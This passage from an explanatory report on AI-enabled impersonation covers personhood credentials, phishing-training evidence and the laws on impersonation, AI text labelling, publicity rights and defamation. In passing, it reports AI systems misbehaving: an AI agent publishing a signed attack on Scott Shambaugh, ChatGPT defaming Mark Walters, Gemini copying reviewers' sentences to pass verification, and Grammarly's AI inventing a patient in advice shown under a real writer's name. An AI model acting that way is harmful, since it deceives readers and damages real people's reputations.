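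Privacy is the main objection. The issuer has to check each applicant, perhaps against identity documents or a biometric scan, and someone could steal or misuse that data. A flaw in the cryptography, or a government order to weaken protection, could expose people who had relied on being anonymous. Even if the design worked perfectly, websites might start requiring the credential for activities that don't need it, such as reading the news.

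The credential would also exclude some people. Someone without identity papers, a suitable phone or a permanent address may be unable to get one, and a refugee may have good reason not to approach a government issuer. If an agency accepted comments only from credential holders, the genuine comments it lost from these groups might outnumber the forged ones it stopped. Adler and colleagues recognise problems of access, free expression and the power of issuers. Having several issuers would reduce some of these problems, but a person could then obtain a credential from each, which weakens the limit of one per person.

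An agency could make the credential optional and report verified and unverified comments separately. Officials could then see whether the two groups differed, without discarding anyone's comment. This would preserve the right to comment anonymously, although officials might come to ignore the unverified group.

### Training people to notice

Many employers rely on training to make staff more suspicious. Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested such training at UC San Diego Health in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). Over eight months, they sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees. They examined the mandatory annual course and "embedded" training, which appears when an employee clicks a simulated phishing link. They randomly assigned employees to different versions of the embedded training or to none.

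Employees who had recently taken the annual course were about as likely to fall for the emails as those who had taken it longer ago. Embedded training reduced phishing rates by only 1.7%, according to Witts in *Phishing Training Falls Short*. The training prevented about 17 failures per 1,000 simulated emails if that figure means percentage points, and far fewer if it means a proportional reduction.

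One reason may be that few employees read the material. HR Dive reports that about 75% of employees spent a minute or less on the training page, and a third closed it without engaging. The study is therefore strong evidence against training as employers usually deliver it, but weaker evidence about what people could learn from a good course that held their attention.

Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least one malicious link, according to SC Media UK's *Research*, and more than a quarter clicked at least twice. If everyone had received all ten emails and had the same chance of clicking each one, the 56% figure would put that chance at about 8%, and only about 18% of employees would have clicked at least twice. Some people must therefore be considerably more likely to click than others.

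A small improvement also matters less when an attacker can write to many people, because a single stolen password may be all the attacker needs. If each member of a ten-person team has an 8% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one of them clicks is about 57%. If training lowers each person's chance to 6.3%, the chance that at least one clicks falls only to about 48%.

The study measured responses to simulated phishing, and a payment request like the one to Ruth may contain no link. The study didn't test whether teaching bookkeepers to phone before changing bank details works better, but it might, because they would have to remember one procedure instead of judging every email. A payment system could also refuse new bank details until a second employee had recorded a call.

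### Which measure answers which attack

The table compares measures that can provide evidence about a particular message. "Signature" means a digital signature made with the sender's own key, and "asking" means contacting the supposed sender through a channel known beforehand.

| Attack | Watermark | Email authentication | Signature | Asking | Personhood credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email from a forged copy of the firm's exact address | Rarely helps | Stops most, if the policy is to reject | Works if staff expect one | Works | No help |
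| Lookalike address or free account | Rarely helps | No help | Works if staff expect one | Works | No help |
| Hijacked mailbox | Rarely helps | No help | Works if the thief can't use the key | Works if he doesn't control the phone | No help |
| Thousands of invented commenters | May reveal long, unedited AI text | Little help | Little help, as few citizens sign | Works, but slowly | Limits the number |
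| Comments in real people's names | Doesn't show consent | Little help | Works for people who always sign | Works if they answer | Limits the number only |
| False statement in a public figure's style | Doesn't show who approved it | Can confirm a genuine email's domain | Works if the person always signs | Works if the person is honest | No help |

Asking the supposed sender is the most widely useful measure, but it depends on an honest answer. If a politician falsely blames a chatbot for an email he sent, the email's DKIM signature may be useful long after delivery. A screenshot doesn't contain the signature, but a journalist who obtains the original email with its technical headers can often check that the politician's domain signed it and that the words haven't changed. The politician could still claim that someone hijacked his account, but it would be much harder to claim that the email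 never left his office's server.

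## What the law covers

An impostor who deceives Ruth has probably broken the law, whether he wrote the email himself or had a chatbot do it. Most of the laws that apply to him are older than ChatGPT and deal with false claims of identity, the use of a person's name for profit, and damage to a reputation. Newer laws require labels on machine-written text, but the labels don't identify the sender. None of these laws gives anyone ownership of a writing style.

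### False claims of identity

Ruth's impostor committed fraud because he lied to get money. American prosecutors usually charge such schemes as wire fraud, a federal crime. They have to prove that the sender meant to cheat someone, but not that the email sounded like Martin.

Some states also treat online impersonation as a crime, even if no money changes hands. California's *SB 1411* (2010) added section 528.5 to the state's Penal Code, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without consent credibly impersonates another actual person" online in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud somebody. An impersonation is credible if another person reasonably believed it, or would have. The offence is a misdemeanour, and opening an email account in someone else's name can count, according to Inside Privacy's *California's Online Impersonation Law Comes Into Effect*. The law firm Vondran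 Legal notes that victims can also sue. The section seems unchanged, since Counsel Stack's *California § 528.5* (2026) lists only the original enactment.

This test depends on what a reader would believe, so an impostor can't escape it by showing that a forensic analyst would have rejected his email or that a detector would have flagged it.

The words "another actual person" in section 528.5 exclude the millions of commenters a college student invented in 2017. Comments sent in real residents' names are harder to classify. The sender wants to influence a vote and could deny intending to harm the people named. A court might treat the misuse of their names as harm, but the section requires harm to be a purpose of the impersonation, not just a result.

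The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has a separate rule against posing as a government body, a business, or an officer or employee of either. The rule took effect in April 2024. It already covers emails from someone posing as a company director or a HarperCollins editor, but it doesn't clearly cover posing as a private individual, such as a relative in trouble.

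The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) proposed to close that gap by covering the impersonation of individuals. A later FTC notice describes a second part of the plan, which would make suppliers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that customers would use their products for illegal impersonation. The agency held a hearing in January 2025, the latest step listed in *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, a timeline kept by the consumer group Truth in Advertising. The FTC does not appear to have adopted the proposal by December 2026.

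### Labels on machine-written text

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark generated text in a way that software can recognise. It also requires organisations to tell readers when they publish AI-written text on matters of public interest.

The Digital Omnibus, an EU amending law, postponed the first duty for some systems. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 had to mark their output immediately, while older ones had until 2 December. Both duties now apply in full. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that nobody has to mark content that was in circulation before August. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

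The exceptions are broad. A provider needn't mark text if the system only helped with standard editing or didn't substantially change what the user wrote. A publisher needn't disclose AI use if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Usercentrics' *EU AI Act* calls this the editorial control exemption. It suits newspapers, whose readers can hold an editor to account, but it also means that an article without a label may still have been written by AI.

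These rules do little against a forged statement by a politician, because the forger is unlikely to label it. The Act has a stricter disclosure duty for deepfakes, but defines them as images, audio or video. Ruth's email isn't a published text, and the EU code of practice doesn't call for a mark on text that short.

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, go further. Generated text must carry a visible notice at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point between, and the file's metadata must contain a hidden label. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn readers when they find one. A provider may supply text without the visible notice if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, but the provider must then keep a record of the user for at least six months. That record could help investigators trace a forger or a dissident, which a watermark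 containing no information about the user cannot do.

California's AI Transparency Act requires the makers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users to mark generated images, video and audio and to offer a free tool for detecting them. It doesn't cover generated text, so its rules could apply to a fake video of Martin but not to a fake email from him. Lawmakers postponed the Act's start from January to 2 August 2026.

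### Copyright and writing style

Copyright protects the particular words an author wrote, but not the writing habits that make the author recognisable. A court applied the same distinction to speech in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (Oetken, 2025). Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, accused the company Lovo of using AI to make and sell clones of their voices, and the judge dismissed their copyright claims over the clones. Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) explains that copyright covers the original recordings, but not the abstract qualities of a voice or new recordings that imitate it.

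Copyright protects an author's wording but not their style, which gives a slightly odd result for AI impersonation. In Gupta and Ishihara's experiment, Gemini passed verification largely by copying reviewers' sentences, which could infringe their copyright. A model that imitated someone's style without copying their sentences would be a better impersonator, but it probably wouldn't infringe. There is still a good reason to leave style unprotected, because writers learn by imitating other writers. If a novelist could own short sentences and dry jokes, she could sue many later writers for using them. Whether a company may train a model on an author's books without permission is a separate dispute.

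### Rights in a name, voice or face

The right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their identity. Schneider (2026), in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, contrasts it with copyright, which covers the copying of creative works. New York's version, which dates from 1909, requires written consent before anyone uses a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade. Lehrman and Sage's claims under this law survived, although their copyright claims over the clones failed.

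The protection varies by state. FlowingData's *Why sue Grammarly* (2026) quotes the journalist Julia Angwin's complaint that in some states the right covers only advertising, and in some only celebrities.

"Voice" in these laws means the sound of someone speaking or singing. In 1988 a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford over an advertisement that used a soundalike, even though it didn't name her. A famous novelist could try the same argument against an advertisement that imitated her prose, but the case would be hard to win because far fewer people can recognize a writer's style than a singer's voice. A new lawsuit over music may test how much of a person's identity the law protects. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports that Isbell and other musicians accuse the AI music company Suno of exploiting their "identifying attributes".

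The proposed NO FAKES Act would create a federal right, but it would not cover writing. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a digital replica as a highly realistic computer-generated representation of a person's "voice or visual likeness" in a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission. An email might be a transmission, but a prose style is not a voice as the bill uses the word. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* records that it went onto the Senate's calendar six days later. The full Senate does not seem to have voted on it since.

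### Grammarly's "Expert Review"

The most direct test of these rights in writing concerns Grammarly, a popular writing assistant. In August 2025 its owner, Superhuman, added a feature called Expert Review for customers who paid $12 a month. According to the complaint in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), these customers saw a message that the software was "finding experts to review your piece" and then one that it was "applying ideas from" a named writer, such as Stephen King or Angwin. Brief comments appeared beside the user's text under that writer's name. Clicking one opened a longer suggestion, "inspired" by the expert, and a button to insert sample wording. AI generated the advice, and Superhuman hadn't asked the writers for permission.

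Angwin found out from *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will and I hate it*, an issue of the newsletter Platformer by Casey Newton, who was also one of the "experts". In *Why I'm suing Grammarly* (2026), she describes a suggestion under her name to open a news story about hospital websites with a patient called Laura, whom the software had made up. An investigative reporter who gave that advice could lose her job.

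She sued on 11 March 2026 on behalf of a group that her lawyers believe includes at least hundreds of people. Superhuman disabled the feature that week but said the claims were "without merit". In an interview covered by Futurism, its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, argued that a company should credit people by name when it uses their work, and that this is different from impersonating them.

He has a point about credit, since a textbook doesn't need to ask George Orwell's estate before crediting him with a rule he wrote about clear prose. But Angwin never suggested inventing a patient, so naming her gave her credit for a machine's prediction of what she might say.

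Superhuman can also point to a disclaimer on its support page saying that the names didn't indicate any affiliation or endorsement. Customers are unlikely to have believed that Stephen King was reading their writing himself, but many might reasonably have assumed that he had agreed to lend his name, especially if they never opened the support page. The words "inspired by" imply authorship less strongly than a signature does, and whether the labels amounted to written impersonation depends on how readers understood them.

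For her publicity claim, Angwin's lawyers need to show that the company used her name for trade without written consent, not that it fooled anyone. This makes her case much stronger than it would be under the criminal law on impersonation, which requires both a credible deception and a harmful purpose. In *Will the Grammarly Lawsuit Show Us Yet Another Area Where Existing Law is Enough?* (2026), Authors Alliance expects writers in her position to have a remedy and doubts that Grammarly has a good free-speech defence. Angwin wants a stronger federal law.

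If Superhuman had given the same advice without the writers' names, they would have had little basis for a publicity claim, even though the software would still have been drawing on their published work. The New York law Angwin relies on protects only living people, so it would not help the heirs of the feminist author bell hooks, who died in 2021 and whose name Grammarly also used.

Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists the case before Judge John Koeltl in New York. He does not appear to have ruled on the merits by December 2026.

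### Defamation

A forged text can defame the person named on it if it makes them appear to have said something that damages their reputation. The US Supreme Court ruled on invented quotations in 1991, in a psychoanalyst's lawsuit against the New Yorker. It held that changing a speaker's words can show a knowing falsehood only if the change materially alters the meaning. The quotations that Ars Technica falsely attributed to Scott Shambaugh were mild, so a defamation claim by him would probably have been weak.

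Suing the company behind a model is harder still. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia judge ruled for the company in May 2025. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the judge had three independent grounds: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, Walters hadn't proved OpenAI was at fault, and he had no recoverable damages. The journalist had checked the claim and never published it. A forged letter that thousands of people believed would be a very different case, but the obvious defendant would be the forger.

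In another lawsuit, an activist accused Meta of failing to fix false claims that its AI made about him. The law professor James Grimmelmann told Fortune that preventing such errors was "an honestly difficult problem". That difficulty is a better excuse for making a false statement the first time than for repeating it after someone has complained.

The table shows how American law would probably apply to some of the cases described earlier, if California's impersonation offence covered them all. Only the Grammarly case has gone to court.

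| Case | Impersonation offence | Right of publicity | Defamation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment request in Martin's name | Yes | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Public comment in a real resident's name | Unclear, because of the purpose | Unlikely, unless the use is commercial | Only if the words damage her reputation |
| Comments from invented people | No | No | No |
| Books falsely sold as Jane Friedman's | Probably | Strong claim | Possible, if they make her look incompetent |
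| Grammarly's advice in Angwin's name | Unlikely | Strong claim | Difficult |
| An AI agent's signed attack on Shambaugh | No | Unlikely | Possible for false statements of fact |

### Parody, ghostwriting and anonymous speech

Any law against impersonating someone in writing could apply to people who have good reasons to do it. A satirist may publish a fake letter from a mayor, and the joke may work only if readers believe it for a line or two. California's "credible" test protects obvious parody, but the mayor could argue that a subtle parody fooled people and was meant to harm him.

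The danger remains even if courts usually decide correctly in the end. In 2016, police in Parma, Ohio, arrested Anthony Novak over a Facebook page that mocked their own. They used a different law, against disrupting police operations, and a jury acquitted him. Novak then sued the officers and lost. A clear parody exemption in the statute might have given the police less excuse to arrest him.

The NO FAKES Act has such an exemption, for "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody". But the bill protects platforms from liability if they remove material promptly after a complaint. Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* reports that the trade group NetChoice warned this would encourage platforms to take down lawful material. Three Republican senators also raised free-speech concerns at the committee meeting, according to Cogent Strategies'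 *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. NetChoice's objection seems right, because a platform that gets thousands of complaints has little reason to defend a user's parody. The objection is weaker against laws like California's, where a prosecutor has to prove the impostor's purpose in court.

Extending publicity rights to style would cause more trouble. Lemley (2019) argues that the right of publicity is already too broad, and that its history as a property right makes it harder to limit to protect free speech. A writer who owned her style could sue critics and parodists who had never pretended to be her. Lawmakers could avoid this by banning false attribution instead, so that a parody signed by its real author would be legal however closely it resembled the original.

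Ghostwriting is easier to separate from impersonation because the person named has agreed to it, though that consent can be vague. A senator's staff may answer thousands of letters in her name under a general instruction, and she will never see most of the replies. The law can reasonably treat that instruction as approval, provided the staff keep to positions she holds.

Laws against impersonating real people don't restrict anonymous writers, who don't claim to be anyone else. In 1995, the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. Identity checks for everyone would affect anonymous writers, because a tenant who criticises her landlord may need to hide her name even from the website. Personhood credentials could let her prove that she is a real person without revealing her name, but if she fears exposure, she may not trust them and may say nothing.

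### Who can be reached

A thief who writes to Ruth from another country has clearly committed a crime, but the police would have to identify him, find him and persuade another government to hand him over. For a single stolen deposit, they may not try. New offences would make little difference, because existing ones cover what he did.

Companies with offices and bank accounts are easier for the law to reach. New York's attorney general obtained penalties from several of the marketing firms that fabricated comments on net neutrality, though years later. The FTC's proposed rule would have given the agency a clearer way to pursue suppliers who ignored signs of impersonation. To hold a company like CiviClick liable under such a rule, the FTC would probably have to show that the messages were unlawful impersonations and that the company had reason to know. CiviClick denies sending any message without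 consent. The NO FAKES Act has a narrower test for toolmakers and would cover only products designed, marketed or mainly useful for making unauthorised replicas. General-purpose chatbots would be excluded even if the bill applied to text.

Platforms have more protection because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents Americans from suing a website over what its users post. Manatt's *Privacy and Publicity Claims Under NY Civil Rights Law* describes a ruling that Section 230 also blocks New York publicity claims over other companies' advertisements. In 2021 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia allowed a similar claim under Pennsylvania law, so a platform's protection depends partly on where the victim sues. In September 2026 a judge in California dismissed a lawsuit against Google over scam apps in its store, though the plaintiffs may try again, according to Law360's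 *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. Superhuman would find the Section 230 defence harder to use because its own software generated the advice.

European regulators can fine model providers for failing to mark text, but a victim of impersonation who sued a provider would have to connect the message to a particular model and then show that the provider was at fault. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also ban deceptive impersonation in their terms of use. They usually punish violators by closing their accounts, and the victim generally can't enforce a contract between the provider and the impostor. Since a single fraudulent request can look innocent, the ban is most useful when one account produces hundreds of similar messages under different names. It doesn't affect criminals who use open-weight models.
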